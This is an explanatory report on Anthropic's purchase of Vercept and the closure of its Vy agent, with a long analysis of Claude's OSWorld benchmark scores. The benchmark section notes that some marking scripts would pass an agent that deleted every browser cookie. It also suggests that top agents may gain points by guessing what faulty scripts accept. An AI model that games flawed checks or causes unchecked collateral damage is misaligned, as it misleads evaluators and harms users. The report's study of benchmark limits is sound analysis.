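On the day of the sale, Vercept told customers that its mission had "found a bigger home" at Anthropic and that Vy would shut down in 30 days. The message, signed by Ehsani, Weihs and Girshick, encouraged them to try Anthropic's Claude products while the service wound down. In its own announcement, Anthropic said only that Vercept would close the product "in the coming weeks".

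Aimuengheuwa reported a closing date of 25 March, 28 days after the announcement. Vercept probably used "30 days" as a round figure for a month. A customer who took the phrase literally and planned to finish moving on the thirtieth day, 27 March, would have been two days late.

A month's notice was probably enough for occasional users, who could go back to doing the task by hand or try another agent. It was much less adequate for a business that had built Vy into its routine. A finance team that used Vy to match invoices at the end of each month could still run it for February's accounts but not for March's. Anyone who started using the rebuilt version when it launched on Product Hunt on 7 January could use it for eleven weeks.

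Customers could not keep an old copy of the app running either, as they might with an ordinary desktop program. The app needed VyUI to work out where to click, and VyUI would have become unavailable once Vercept stopped paying for the rented servers it ran on.

GeekWire and SiliconANGLE mention no way to transfer recorded demonstrations or saved runs to Claude. A customer moving to Claude with twenty saved tasks would probably have had to explain each one in words and then check that Claude did it correctly. Checking would take longest for work such as bookkeeping, where mistakes may not be obvious.

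Claude was also an imperfect replacement for Vy at the time. Claude Cowork, released in January 2026, could work with files on the user's computer, browse the web and run plugins, according to SiliconANGLE. That covered some uses of Vy, such as summarising a folder of documents. But Cowork could not operate other programs through the screen until March, and that feature did not initially work on Windows, which Vy had supported since December. A Windows user who needed an agent to click through an old accounting program therefore lost Vy before Cowork could do the same job. Anthropic's computer use tool for developers was already available, but it did not help most office workers.

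The change may have been hardest for people with disabilities who used Vy to control their computers by voice. For them, Vy was a way to use a computer at all. A replacement had to work with both their speech software and the programs they used, and those on Windows had four weeks to find one.

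## Why Vercept sold and Anthropic bought

Vercept announced the closure of Vy less than three months after rebuilding it. Its chief executive said the company still had plenty of money at the time. The people who publicly explained the sale all had money, jobs or reputations at stake, and they disagreed about whether Vercept should have sold.

### What the founders and investors said

Kiana Ehsani wrote on LinkedIn that Vercept was not short of money and already had "a successful product" when the chance to sell came up. GeekWire reported that she presented the sale as a decision about mission rather than money, because the two companies had been working toward the same vision from complementary angles. In their message to customers, Ehsani, Luca Weihs and Ross Girshick also praised Anthropic's focus on "safe, steerable AI systems".

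Ehsani was about to work for Anthropic, so she had good reason to praise it and to show that she had sold from a position of strength. Joining Anthropic for its mission was also lucrative for anyone who received shares. Its valuation roughly doubled from $183 billion in December 2025 to $380 billion in February, and in June Fortune (2026) called it a nearly trillion-dollar company. Shares issued at the February valuation could have been worth about two and a half times as much four months later. Ehsani couldn't have known that in advance, but she could see that the valuation was rising.

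Part of her explanation is believable regardless of her interests. Vercept's model found things on the screen but relied on other models for at least some of the planning, while Anthropic was training a general model that could do both. By joining Anthropic, Vercept's researchers could hope to influence how that model learned to use a screen, rather than only build around whatever model a larger company released.

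Oren Etzioni, a co-founder and investor, called the outcome "sad" on LinkedIn. He told GeekWire that after little more than a year, with "so much traction" and a fantastic team, "we're basically throwing in the towel". He was disappointed with parts of the acquisition process, but he praised his colleagues and wished them well. Dataconomy reported that he blamed the early exit partly on a lack of hiring on the business side.

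According to GeekWire, Etzioni was the founder and technical director of AI2 Incubator and a venture partner at Madrona, both of which had backed Vercept. He may therefore have profited from the sale in more than one way. That makes his criticism more credible, since investors usually prefer to describe a profitable sale as a triumph.

But Etzioni may also have wanted to take a bigger risk than the other founders. Suppose Vercept could have sold for $150 million or stayed independent, with a one-in-five chance of being worth $1 billion and otherwise being worth nothing. Staying independent would have been worth $200 million on average. Someone with stakes in many companies can take that gamble, but a founder with most of her wealth in one company, and an offer of a job and shares from the buyer, may sensibly take the $150 million.

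This difference in incentives can't fully explain the quarrel, because Seth Bannon, the lead investor in the seed round, also had stakes in many companies but sided with the founders. He answered Etzioni's LinkedIn post with a version of Theodore Roosevelt's "Man in the Arena", a passage from a 1910 speech that credits the person who makes the attempt rather than the critic. Etzioni then explained his concerns at greater length, and Bannon disputed them.

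Bannon had an interest in defending the sale too. His firm was a seller, and venture investors compete for founders, who tend to choose backers known for loyalty. Roosevelt's passage is a better defence of the founders' courage than of their decision, because it doesn't address whether Vercept could have succeeded alone.

Ehsani and Etzioni did agree that Vercept was doing well, but neither gave figures for users, revenue or customer retention. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because each was making an argument that depended on Vercept doing well. Ehsani argued that she had not been forced to sell, and Etzioni argued that there was something worth keeping.

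Etzioni had been more cautious about agents in general at an event shortly before the sale. He said an agent could save an hour and a half on one request and produce garbage on a nearly identical one. "We haven't achieved artificial reliability," he said. He did think people could already delegate small, specific workflows, and gave Vercept as an example. But a business that has to check every result saves less time and will pay less for the product.

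His complaint about hiring is plausible, since all four of the original full-time founders were researchers. But it explains slow sales better than it explains the decision to sell the company. If Vercept really had a comfortable runway, it could have used some of the money to hire salespeople.

### Matt Deitke's move to Meta

Deitke had left Vercept for a much better deal at Meta, where he started at the new Superintelligence Lab on 14 July 2025 after Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, recruited him personally. According to a New York Times report cited in IBTimes UK's *AI Whiz Kid Turned Down $125 Million From Meta*, Deitke first refused $125 million because he preferred to stay with Vercept. After Zuckerberg met him, Meta doubled the offer to as much as $250 million in cash and stock over four years.

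The newspaper attributed its account to two people close to the discussions. Deitke told GeekWire that he had received an offer shortly after talking to Zuckerberg but declined to give details. Ehsani wrote that the rumours about pay at the lab were true, and joked that she and the other founders looked forward to joining Deitke on his private island. Neither confirmed the $250 million figure.

If the figure is right, Meta offered Deitke almost four times the $67 million at which investors had valued Vercept six months earlier. His pay would have averaged $62.5 million a year. Vercept could not have matched that in cash, and its shares would have made up the difference only if Deitke believed they would become far more valuable.

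The timing suggests that his departure did not force Vercept to sell. More than seven months passed between his first day at Meta and the announcement of the sale. In that time Vercept hired more people, rebuilt Vy and brought it to Windows. Neither Ehsani nor Etzioni gave the departure as a reason for the sale in the remarks that GeekWire reported.

When Deitke left, Ehsani said that she, Girshick and Weihs were "fully committed" to building the company. Deitke said he was "very excited and bullish on Vercept". These remarks are weak evidence about Vercept's health, because a chief executive who has just lost a co-founder needs to reassure staff and customers, and a departing founder has little reason to criticise his friends. The work Vercept completed after he left is better evidence that it could manage without him.

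Deitke's departure could still have made a sale more likely. Vercept lost the person who had led Molmo, the Ai2 project closest to its own technology, and the remaining founders learned how much a large company might pay for people like them. Investors would also have learned that one job offer could take away a quarter of the full-time founders. Deitke's reasons for choosing Meta also applied to Vercept's position. He told GeekWire that Meta had the money, and the "distribution with users", to make really incredible products.

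### Competing with the makers of general models

By February 2026 Vercept had many large competitors. GeekWire listed OpenAI's Operator, Google's Project Mariner, Amazon's Nova Act and Anthropic's Claude Cowork, and noted that Microsoft was pushing its Copilot assistant toward screen-level automation on Windows.

Vy could control desktop programs, while Operator, Mariner and Nova Act worked mainly in web browsers and Cowork could not yet control other desktop programs. Vercept therefore still had something distinctive to sell to an office with an old accounting program. But Microsoft makes Windows and many of the programs that offices use on it, so it has access to both that no startup can match. Anthropic was also only a month away from letting Cowork control other desktop programs.

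Vercept also faced competition from free software. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that let people assign tasks through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, had rapidly become popular. OpenAI hired its creator, Peter Steinberger, the week before Anthropic announced the Vercept purchase. Users could choose between a free agent and several from companies with far more money than Vercept.

Vercept's deeper problem was that the large laboratories' general models were getting better at the skill it specialised in. In its announcement of the purchase, Anthropic reported that its Sonnet models' scores on OSWorld had risen from under 15% in late 2024 to 72.5%. They had made that progress before Vercept's team arrived. As general models get better at finding the right button, customers have less reason to pay for a separate specialist model.

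Better general models also helped Vercept, since Vy could complete more tasks with a better planner. But they helped the laboratories' own agents at least as much, and Vercept had to pay to use the models. Suppose Vy sent all 200 screens of a long task to a rented planner. At Anthropic's estimate of 1,000 to 1,800 tokens per screenshot, the task would use 200,000 to 360,000 tokens and cost $0.60 to $1.08 at an assumed price of $3 per million. A customer who ran ten such tasks every working day would cost Vercept roughly $130 to $240 a month, many times the price of a basic chatbot subscription.

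Vercept could have reduced this cost by calling the planner less often, which its own model, VyUI, may have made possible. Still, a laboratory running its own model doesn't pay another company's profit margin. It can also offer computer use as part of a subscription that people already buy for writing or programming, while Vercept had to persuade them to pay for another product.

Vercept had some advantages as an independent company. It could switch planners whenever a better one appeared, while Anthropic was unlikely to put an OpenAI model inside Claude. Vercept could also concentrate on customers the AI labs served badly, such as people who controlled their computers by voice. At least one long-term user preferred Vy to Claude's computer use, and the founders had money to keep going. So Etzioni's view that Vercept should have continued was reasonable. Competition made selling attractive,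 but there is no good evidence that it forced Vercept to sell.

Shares in UiPath, the automation company, fell 3.6% on the day the purchase was announced, according to an Investing.com item carried by the jobs site Simplify. Investors seem to have taken Anthropic's move seriously, but a one-day fall of that size can have many causes, so it is weak evidence of how much Vercept itself mattered.

### What Anthropic wanted

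Anthropic said it bought Vercept for the team's expertise. It wrote that the founders had spent years thinking about how AI systems can see and act in ordinary software, and that this expertise "maps directly onto some of the hardest problems" it was working on. It added that computer use would let Claude solve problems that were impossible with code alone. The acquisition criteria it described were all about teams' ambitions, their work on AI capabilities, and their commitment to safety and rigour. It ended the announcement by inviting engineers to apply for jobs.

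Anthropic didn't mention VyUI or Vy's customers as reasons to buy. It had an interest in emphasizing the team instead, because praising new hires helps to recruit others, while saying that Claude needed another company's model would have made Claude look weak. GeekWire wrote that the deal would bring both Vercept's technology and its employees into Anthropic. The buyer of a whole company normally gets its code and models, but may not use them.

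The most useful parts of Vercept's technology may have been the least visible, such as its methods for collecting training examples or for testing whether an agent had finished a task. These would have been easier to apply to Claude than VyUI would. Claude is a general model that chooses its own clicks, so Anthropic had no obvious need to attach VyUI to it. The people who developed those methods could also rebuild them at Anthropic, which is another reason to value the staff above the code.

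Anthropic may also have wanted to keep the team away from its rivals. Meta had already recruited one founder, and OpenAI had just hired Steinberger, but neither Anthropic nor the founders mentioned another bidder. Removing Vy as a competitor was probably a smaller benefit, since Vercept had only about twenty employees and many larger companies were building similar products.

### Anthropic's other purchases

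Anthropic bought at least six companies between December 2025 and October 2026. The first was Bun, which makes a toolkit for JavaScript programmers, and Anthropic treated it very differently from Vercept. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic makes first acquisition with purchase of Bun to accelerate Claude Code* (2025) reported that Bun's price was undisclosed.

Bun had more than 7 million downloads a month, and Anthropic wanted its team to build infrastructure for Claude Code, which was already earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. Anthropic said Bun would remain open source, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Acquires Software Maker Bun To Advance Claude Code*. Maintaining Bun made commercial sense because its users were also potential customers for Claude Code. Vy, by contrast, did much the same job Anthropic wanted Claude to do.

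The purchase of Coefficient Bio in April 2026 was closer to a pure purchase of staff. Coefficient was about eight months old and developed AI models for biology research. Anthropic paid more than $400 million in stock, according to a letter the venture firm Dimension sent to its investors, cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reportedly acquires medical AI startup Coefficient Bio for $400M+* (2026). Coefficient had fewer than ten employees, according to *Operating Company Software* from the deals database PrivSource, so the price was more than $40 million per employee. They joined Anthropic's health care and life sciences team, reported Newcomer, the publication that obtained the letter.

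The price of Coefficient shows how much Anthropic would pay for a small group of specialists, but it is a poor guide to the price of Vercept. At the same price per employee, Vercept would have cost more than $800 million, and Etzioni would probably have described the result as more than "a positive return". Dimension, which owned half of Coefficient, boasted of an annualised return of 38,513%.

In May 2026 Anthropic bought Stainless, one of its suppliers. Stainless makes software that turns an API's description into code libraries, which programmers use to connect their products to a service. The software had generated all of Anthropic's official libraries, and hundreds of other companies relied on it. Anthropic (2026) said it wanted the team to improve Claude's ability to connect to data and tools, but did not say in the announcement whether Stainless would keep serving those other companies.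 The founder, Alex Rattray, said his team would continue its work "on the platform where it matters most", which suggests that Claude would come first.

Within three months, Anthropic bought both Stainless and Vercept, which took opposite approaches to helping agents use software. Stainless helps an agent reach software through an API or a connector, while Vercept's technology was for software that has neither. Etzioni had dismissed APIs and web scraping as "rickety infrastructure" that breaks whenever something changes, but Anthropic evidently didn't think it had to choose between the two approaches.

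| Company | Date of purchase | What happened to the product | What Anthropic seems to have wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | December 2025 | Remained open source | Code and staff |
| Vercept | February 2026 | Closed within a month | Staff, perhaps some technology |
| Coefficient Bio | April 2026 | No widely used product to close | Staff |
| Stainless | May 2026 | No plan for outside customers in the announcement | Staff and code |

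Two purchases in October 2026 were again very different. Opaque Systems had developed technology that let AI systems use sensitive data while the computer's hardware protected it. Companies already used this technology in working AI products, according to *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems* (Kovacs, 2026), so Anthropic probably wanted the technology as well as the people. The other company, Mithril Medicine, had only one person, who had used Claude for research on muscle disease, according to the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026).

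Anthropic formed Ode, a services company, with money from several finance firms. Ode bought Fractional AI in May and Casper Studios by August, Millward (2026) reported in *Anthropic-Affiliated AI Services Company Ode Acquires Casper Studios*. Both firms helped businesses adopt AI, and Fractional's co-founders went on to lead Ode. Ode probably bought the firms mainly for their staff, because a consulting business consists largely of its people and their client relationships.

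When Anthropic bought Bun, it described its approach to acquisitions as "strategic" and "disciplined". It later completed due diligence on the startup Decart AI and then ended talks to buy it for about $6 billion, according to *Anthropic Walks Away From ₹52,800 Crore Deal To Acquire Decart AI* (Kanchwala, 2026). This somewhat supports that description, at least for very large deals, but Anthropic had much less to lose on a company the size of Vercept.

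### How well "acqui-hire" fits

An acqui-hire is the purchase of a company mainly for its staff, after which the buyer usually shuts down the product. The Vercept deal fits this definition well because Anthropic shut down Vy, cited the team's expertise as the reason for the deal, and gave the founders work on Claude. If Anthropic had mainly wanted Vy's customers, it would have had good reason to keep Vy running until Claude could do the same work on their computers.

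Madrona also treated the people as the main asset. It wrote of Vercept and Statsig that Anthropic and OpenAI had "decided they had to bring these teams inside". Madrona had an interest in flattering the founders it invests in, but its description matches what Anthropic did.

The word "acquihire" can mislead here because people often use it for the rescue of a failing startup, in which the staff get jobs and the investors get little or nothing. Ehsani and Etzioni both denied that Vercept was failing, and Etzioni made money. The sale of Coefficient Bio is a better comparison. It was also mainly about staff, and its investors did extremely well.

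Anthropic could have tried to hire the three founders without buying Vercept. Meta had hired Deitke that way, and the reported $250 million was for him alone. Hiring only the founders might have been cheaper, but they would have had to leave their colleagues and investors behind, and Anthropic would have had no right to Vercept's code. Buying the company let the team move together and gave the shareholders something for their stakes.

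## What benchmark scores say about Claude before and after the purchase

Claude's scores on OSWorld, which Anthropic cited when it announced the purchase, kept rising after Vercept's team arrived. Knowing what OSWorld measures and what else changed between scores helps in judging whether the team contributed to the rise.

### How OSWorld marks a task

*OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents 369 tasks for Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. The tasks use the Chrome browser, the Thunderbird email program, the VLC media player, the VS Code editor, the GIMP image editor, LibreOffice's programs for documents, spreadsheets and slides, and system tools such as the file manager. Of these tasks, 268 involve a single application and 101 involve several. About 30 of the 369 are impossible because the software lacks the requested feature, and the agent earns the point only by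 declaring the task infeasible.

Each task runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the testers can reset. One script prepares the machine, the agent does its work, and a second script inspects the result. In one task, the user asks the agent to update a bookkeeping sheet with recent transactions from a folder. The test goes like this:

1. The first script copies a spreadsheet and several pictures of receipts to the desktop, then opens the spreadsheet.
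2. The agent reads the receipts and enters the transactions.
3. When the agent declares that it has finished, the second script brings the spreadsheet's window to the front and copies the file out of the machine.
4. The script compares certain cells, starting with A1 to A8, with the same cells in a correct version that the researchers made.

If a receipt shows $48.20 and the agent enters $42.80 in one of those cells, the comparison should fail, even if every click was accurate. An agent that opens the wrong file, notices and goes back loses no credit, because the script checks only the final state.

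This scoring method can miss damage. In another task, the agent must delete any cookies Amazon has saved in the browser. In the simplified version that Xie, Zhang and colleagues published, the script checks only that Amazon's cookies are gone. An agent that deleted every cookie, and so logged the user out of every website, would apparently pass.

The researchers also tested computer science students who had basic software skills but had not seen the tasks or used the programs before. The students completed 72.36% of the tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds. The best AI agent in the paper completed 12.24%, and the best one working from screenshots alone completed 5.8%.

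Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.5%, almost exactly the same as the students. Someone who uses LibreOffice every day would probably have beaten the students, so matching them doesn't mean Sonnet 4.6 is as good as an experienced office worker. The students also took the test before its makers repaired many faulty tasks, so a new group would probably score higher today.

Those repairs produced OSWorld-Verified. XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that maintains the benchmark, describes them in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). The lab had about ten people work for two months on some 300 reported problems. Some websites had changed their layout or begun to block automated visitors. Some checks had rejected correct work. For example, one task asked for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, and the revised check had to accept the answer whether or not the agent also changed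 the empty line between them. Agents used an extension to complete another task that the researchers had marked as impossible.

### Claude's scores from 2024 to 2026

XLANG Lab runs an agent on its own machines before listing the result as verified, so its results can be used to check Anthropic's figures. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, an August 2026 copy of those results, lists Sonnet 4.6 at 72.1%. Anthropic reported 72.5%, a difference of one or two tasks.

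The table combines the official results with Anthropic's own. A step is one round in which the agent looks at the screen and acts. Opus, Fable and Mythos are more expensive lines of Claude than Sonnet. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards.

| Claude model | Date of result | Score | Test and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | under 15% | Original OSWorld, Anthropic |
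| 3.7 Sonnet | July 2025 | 35.6% | Verified, 100 steps, official |
| Sonnet 4 | July 2025 | 41.4% | Verified, 100 steps, official |
| Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | 62.9% | Verified, 100 steps, official |
| Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 72.5% | Anthropic (official: 72.1% in March) |
| *Purchase of Vercept* | *25 February 2026* | | |
| Mythos Preview | by June 2026 | 79.6%, later 85.4% | Verified, Anthropic, before and after a change in its test software |
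| Opus 4.8 | by June 2026 | 83.4% | Verified, 100 steps, Anthropic's revised software |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 85.0% | Verified, 100 steps, Anthropic (official: 86.0% in August) |
| Opus 5 | August 2026 | 83.4% | Verified, 100 steps, official |
| Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 41.7% | OSWorld 2.0, a different and harder test |

Opus 4.5, released before the purchase, scored 66.3% according to Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)*, and Opus 4.7 scored 82.8%.

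The first score in the table is hard to compare with the rest because the test and the number of permitted steps both changed. Xie, Zhang and colleagues stopped agents after 15 steps. On the verified version, Sonnet 4.5 completed 42.9% of tasks in 15 steps, 58.1% in 50 and 62.9% in 100. LLM Stats also gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 22.0% on an "extended" version of OSWorld, which probably allowed more steps. From that score, the rise to 72.5% is about 50 points instead of more than 57.

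These changes can reverse a ranking. In ByteDance's comparison, OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent was well ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on OSWorld, but on the official leaderboard, with 50 steps each, Claude leads 35.8% to 31.3%.

Even so, Claude improved before the purchase. With the same 100-step limit, its official score doubled from 35.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to 72.1% for Sonnet 4.6, released a year later.

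After the purchase, Anthropic changed its test harness, the software that connects the model to the computer. According to Steel.dev, which collects agent scores, the revised harness fixed a problem with the zoom tool and allowed the model up to 128,000 tokens per turn. Anthropic originally reported 79.6% for Mythos Preview. Steel.dev gives 85.4% for the same model with the new harness, maximum effort and an average over five runs.

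Better testing conditions therefore added 5.8 points without a new model. Anthropic published Sonnet 4.6's score of 72.5% before this change, so the 12.5-point gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Fable 5 probably overstates how much the model improved. If Sonnet 4.6 had also gained 5.8 points, the gap would be 6.7 points. That is a rough guess, because a weaker model might benefit more or less from a better zoom tool.

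Other companies have got even higher scores from the same model. On the official leaderboard, Sonnet 4.6 rises from 72.1% to 81.5% when it runs inside Pointer's agent, which lets it write and run code as well as click. This closes most of the gap with Opus 5's score.

Anthropic's newest models are harder to place in this series. On its product page, Anthropic calls Opus 5.5 its best Opus model for vision and computer use, but the text gives no OSWorld score to support the claim. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports improvements in vision, which should help a model read a screen but won't necessarily help it complete more tasks.

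### How much of a difference is chance

Two models tested in exactly the same way can still differ by luck. OSWorld's tasks are a sample of the many its makers might have written, and a different set would have suited some models better. For a score p on n tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

For Sonnet 4.6, that gives

1.96 × √(0.725 × 0.275 / 369) ≈ 0.046.

A score of 72.5% has a margin of error of plus or minus 4.6 points, so it is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 68% to 77%. Most testers leave out eight tasks that need a Google Drive account, but the margin with the remaining 361 is still 4.6 points. At a score of 85%, the margin falls to 3.7 points.

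The useful figure for comparing two models on the same test is the number of tasks that only one of them completes. Fable 5 scored 85.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 83.4%, or about 307 and 301 of the 361 tasks. Fable alone might have completed 18 tasks, for example, and Opus alone 12. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to win any of those 30 tasks, and the winner would lead by ten or fewer about 95% of the time. A lead of six is therefore very weak evidence of which model is better.

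A model's score also varies when the test is repeated, because the model doesn't make the same choices every time. An agent from the company Simular, using GPT-5, took the test ten times, and its scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Most models on the official leaderboard took it only once. Anthropic averaged five runs for Fable 5, which reduces this variation but not the variation from the choice of tasks.

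The 12.5-point gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Fable 5 is too large to be chance. The 0.6-point gap between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 could be, since it amounts to about two tasks.

### Claude's rivals

In June 2026, R&D World (2026) listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 78.7%, compared with 85.0% for Fable 5. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 76.2%. It scored 78.3% on the official board when it ran inside an agent from the company Laiye that could also run code. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 reached 80.7% in July. Alibaba reported 86.1% for Qwen3.8-Max, which is within the margin of error of Fable 5's score.

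Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, scored 73.1% in April, slightly more than Sonnet 4.6. Xiaomi reported 82.0% for MiMo-V2.6-Pro. OpenAI and Google have since released GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, so these scores don't show which company leads now.

XLANG Lab measured Holo3-35B-A3B, a specialised computer-use model from H Company, at 80.4% in April 2026, two months after Vercept sold. The model's two runs varied a good deal, but it was clearly ahead of Sonnet 4.6 running alone. A specialist could still compete with the large laboratories on this test, which gives some support to Oren Etzioni's view that Vercept gave up too early, though it doesn't show that a specialist could have found enough customers.

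### How much of OSWorld tests the screen

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, found that much of the OSWorld benchmark requires little pointing or clicking. One of its researchers examined every task, and a second checked a random sample. About 15% of the tasks require only a terminal, a window for typed commands. In another 30%, an agent can replace much of the clicking with commands and short programs.

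In one of these tasks, the agent must fill every blank cell in a block of a spreadsheet with the value above it. A person would do this through the menus or cell by cell, but an agent can write a few lines of Python that change the file directly, and the result will pass the marking script. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install Python packages for handling spreadsheets even though the testers had not given the model a separate tool for running code.

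This matters because Vercept's team specialised in reading and operating the screen. Suppose a model completes all of the 45% of tasks that it could script with little clicking. If its total score is 72.5%, it completes only half of the other tasks, since (72.5 − 45) / 55 = 0.5. If its total is 85%, it completes 73% of them. Real models also fail some of the tasks they could script, so they must do better than this on the rest to reach the same totals. Still, two models with the same total could differ widely in how well they use a screen.

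Most of the tasks are also short. The median task takes six actions, such as clicking or typing, and only 12% take more than 20. This is one reason a score of 85% doesn't mean Claude could do 85% of an office worker's job.

About 10% of the tasks contain serious errors, according to Epoch AI. In one, the agent must find rental cars available from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the script also requires a noon pick-up, which the instruction doesn't mention. In another, the agent must zoom out "a little bit" in a spreadsheet, and the script accepts any reduction, even to an unreadable 10%. In a third, the expected answer to a calculation is wrong.

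Some errors make a task too hard and others make it too easy, so they don't set an exact ceiling on scores, but they do make scores near 90% hard to interpret. In August, an agent from Intelligence Indeed that can run code led the official leaderboard with 90.2%. An agent at that level may be gaining its last few points by guessing what a faulty script will accept.

Epoch AI also found many instructions ambiguous. Its two researchers disagreed about whether "align the first textbox" in a slide presentation meant moving the box or only the text inside it. Guessing what the user meant is useful in an assistant, but it is a different skill from operating a computer.

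The benchmark keeps changing too. About 10% of the tasks depend on live websites, and XLANG Lab altered another 10% of the instructions between its July 2025 revision and Epoch AI's review. XLANG Lab wrote that the July revision mainly changed the marking scripts and left the instructions alone unless a change was necessary, but Epoch AI found changes to most of the instructions. Many of those changes may have been small clarifications, but even these can make a task easier.

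XLANG Lab has good reason to keep correcting errors in the tasks, such as wrong answer keys, but a model tested in 2026 may score higher than one tested in 2025 partly because the test has become fairer. XLANG Lab has tried to limit this problem by publishing a log of its fixes and testing agents on a common system. This makes results from the same period easier to compare, but old scores remain out of date until someone retests the old models.

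### Longer and harder tests

On 26 June 2026 XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0, which has 108 tasks. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, roughly fifty times as long as in the original OSWorld. *OSWorld2.0* (2026) argues that earlier benchmarks were too short and too unrealistic to reveal the weaknesses of the best agents.

The new test marks each task at many checkpoints. Epoch AI explains that the strict score counts only tasks in which an agent passes every checkpoint, while the partial score gives credit for each checkpoint passed. For example, an agent that passes each of 20 independent checkpoints 95% of the time would have a partial score of about 95% but a strict score of 36%.

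Fable 5.1 completed 45 of the 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a strict score of 41.7%, according to AnotherWrapper's index *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* in September 2026. With so few tasks, the margin of error is about 9 points either way, twice as large as on the original test. The previous Fable scored 86% on OSWorld-Verified, where tasks take a person a few minutes, but Fable 5.1 failed to finish more than half of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks, which take an hour or two.

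Anthropic has also moved to the new test. Its *System Card* for Opus 5 (2026), a document on the model's abilities and risks, lists OSWorld 2.0 among the evaluations and describes computer use as one of the model's largest gains. The *System Card* for Fable 5.1 (2026) does the same. The change makes sense because OSWorld-Verified leaves little room for improvement, but it ends the series of scores that began in 2024. Because the tests differ, scoring 86% on the old one and 41.7% on the new one doesn't mean that Claude got worse.

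Some other tests of long tasks measure more than screen use. AutomationBench measures how well models carry out business workflows. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% on it and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%. The Remote Labor Index uses real jobs of the kind companies give freelancers. Claude's score on it rose from 17.9% with Fable 5.1 to 41.3% with Fable 5.2 two months later, according to Anthropic's figures, cited in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026). Agents need planning and knowledge of the job for such work, so a higher score could come from many improvements unrelated to clicking.

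### Whether Vercept's team made a difference

The rise to 72.5% can't be due to Vercept's team, because Anthropic released Sonnet 4.6 before it bought the company. The largest jump between successive Sonnet models also came before the purchase, so Anthropic could make very large gains in computer use without Vercept. With 100 steps, Sonnet 4.5 scored 21.5 points more than Sonnet 4, while Fable 5 later scored 13.9 points more than Sonnet 4.6. The smaller later gain doesn't mean that progress slowed, because gains are harder to make near the top of the scale.

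Vercept's team could have contributed to the later scores. Fable 5 appeared within about four months of the purchase, and AI companies usually start work on a large model well before its release. The new staff probably arrived too late to shape most of its training, but they could have helped with the final stages. They could have improved the harness faster. Specialists in reading screens would be well suited to fixing a zoom tool, though Steel.dev doesn't say who fixed it.

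But too much else changed at the same time. Fable is a more expensive model line than Sonnet. Anthropic also had new training data and methods, more experience and probably more computing power. Any of these could have raised the score.

Anthropic's rivals also improved over the same period, without Vercept's team. Moonshot's Kimi rose from 63.3% in January to 73.1% in April. Alibaba rose from 73.3% with Qwen 3.7 Plus in May to 86.1% with Qwen3.8-Max. That gain of 12.8 points is almost as large as the 13.9 points between Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Fable 5. The comparison is crude, because Alibaba and Anthropic each moved to a different line of model and Alibaba reported its second score itself. Still, Anthropic did not clearly pull away from its competitors after the purchase, as it might have if the team had made a very large difference.

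Anthropic could measure the effect much better than outsiders can. It could train two models identically, except that only one would use data or methods developed by Vercept's team, and then test both with the same harness and step limit. This would be expensive with full-sized models, but testing smaller ones could still be useful.

A cheaper experiment would be to rerun Sonnet 4.6 with the current harness on both OSWorld-Verified and OSWorld 2.0. This would separate progress in the models from progress in the software around them. It wouldn't isolate the team's contribution, since the team may have worked on both.

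Outsiders could also check whether Claude's scores rose more on tasks that require clicking than on tasks it can script, as they should have if Vercept's team made it better at using the screen. Epoch AI counts about 199 OSWorld tasks of the first kind and 162 of the second. With success rates around 80%, and treating each score as a separate sample, the two gains would have to differ by about 12 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Testing the old and new models on the same tasks would reduce that figure somewhat, but OSWorld probably has too few tasks to reveal a modest effect. Even a clear result would show only that Anthropic had improved Claude's use of the screen, which it was already doing before it hired anyone from Vercept.

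## Claude's screen control after the purchase: releases, use and security tests

On 23 March 2026, 26 days after announcing the purchase, Anthropic gave Pro and Max subscribers a version of Claude that could operate their computers. It was a research preview, an early version that Anthropic expected to make mistakes. Claude could open files, click through programs and type into them from within Claude Cowork or Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026).

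SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic's Claude gets computer use capabilities in preview* (2026) reported that the feature worked only on Macs at first. Windows support followed on 3 April, according to an update to The Decoder's *Claude Code and Cowork now let Anthropic's AI take control* (2026). Vy's Mac users could try both agents for two days before Vy closed on 25 March. Its Windows users then had neither agent for nine days.

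Anthropic had released a companion feature, Dispatch, the week before. It gives a user one continuous conversation with Claude across phone and desktop. With both features, someone on a train could ask for a morning briefing and Claude would put it together on the computer at home. A programmer could ask Claude to change some code, run the tests and submit the result for review. The computer had to be awake, with the Claude app open.

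### What Vercept's team contributed

Kiana Ehsani wrote on X that her team had shipped its first product less than four weeks after joining Anthropic, The Decoder reported. She wrote that everyone involved had worried that the acquisition would slow them down, but that the opposite happened. Her timeline fits the dates if the team started on the day of the announcement, 26 days before the March release.

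The Decoder also reported that the feature partly uses Vercept's technology. It cited Ehsani for the timing but gave no source for the technology. Anthropic said in February that Vercept's team would work on Claude's computer use, but its March launch post for the feature doesn't mention Vercept. Ehsani worked for Anthropic by then, so her post is good evidence that the team took part, but it doesn't show whether they used Vercept's code or improved something Anthropic already had.

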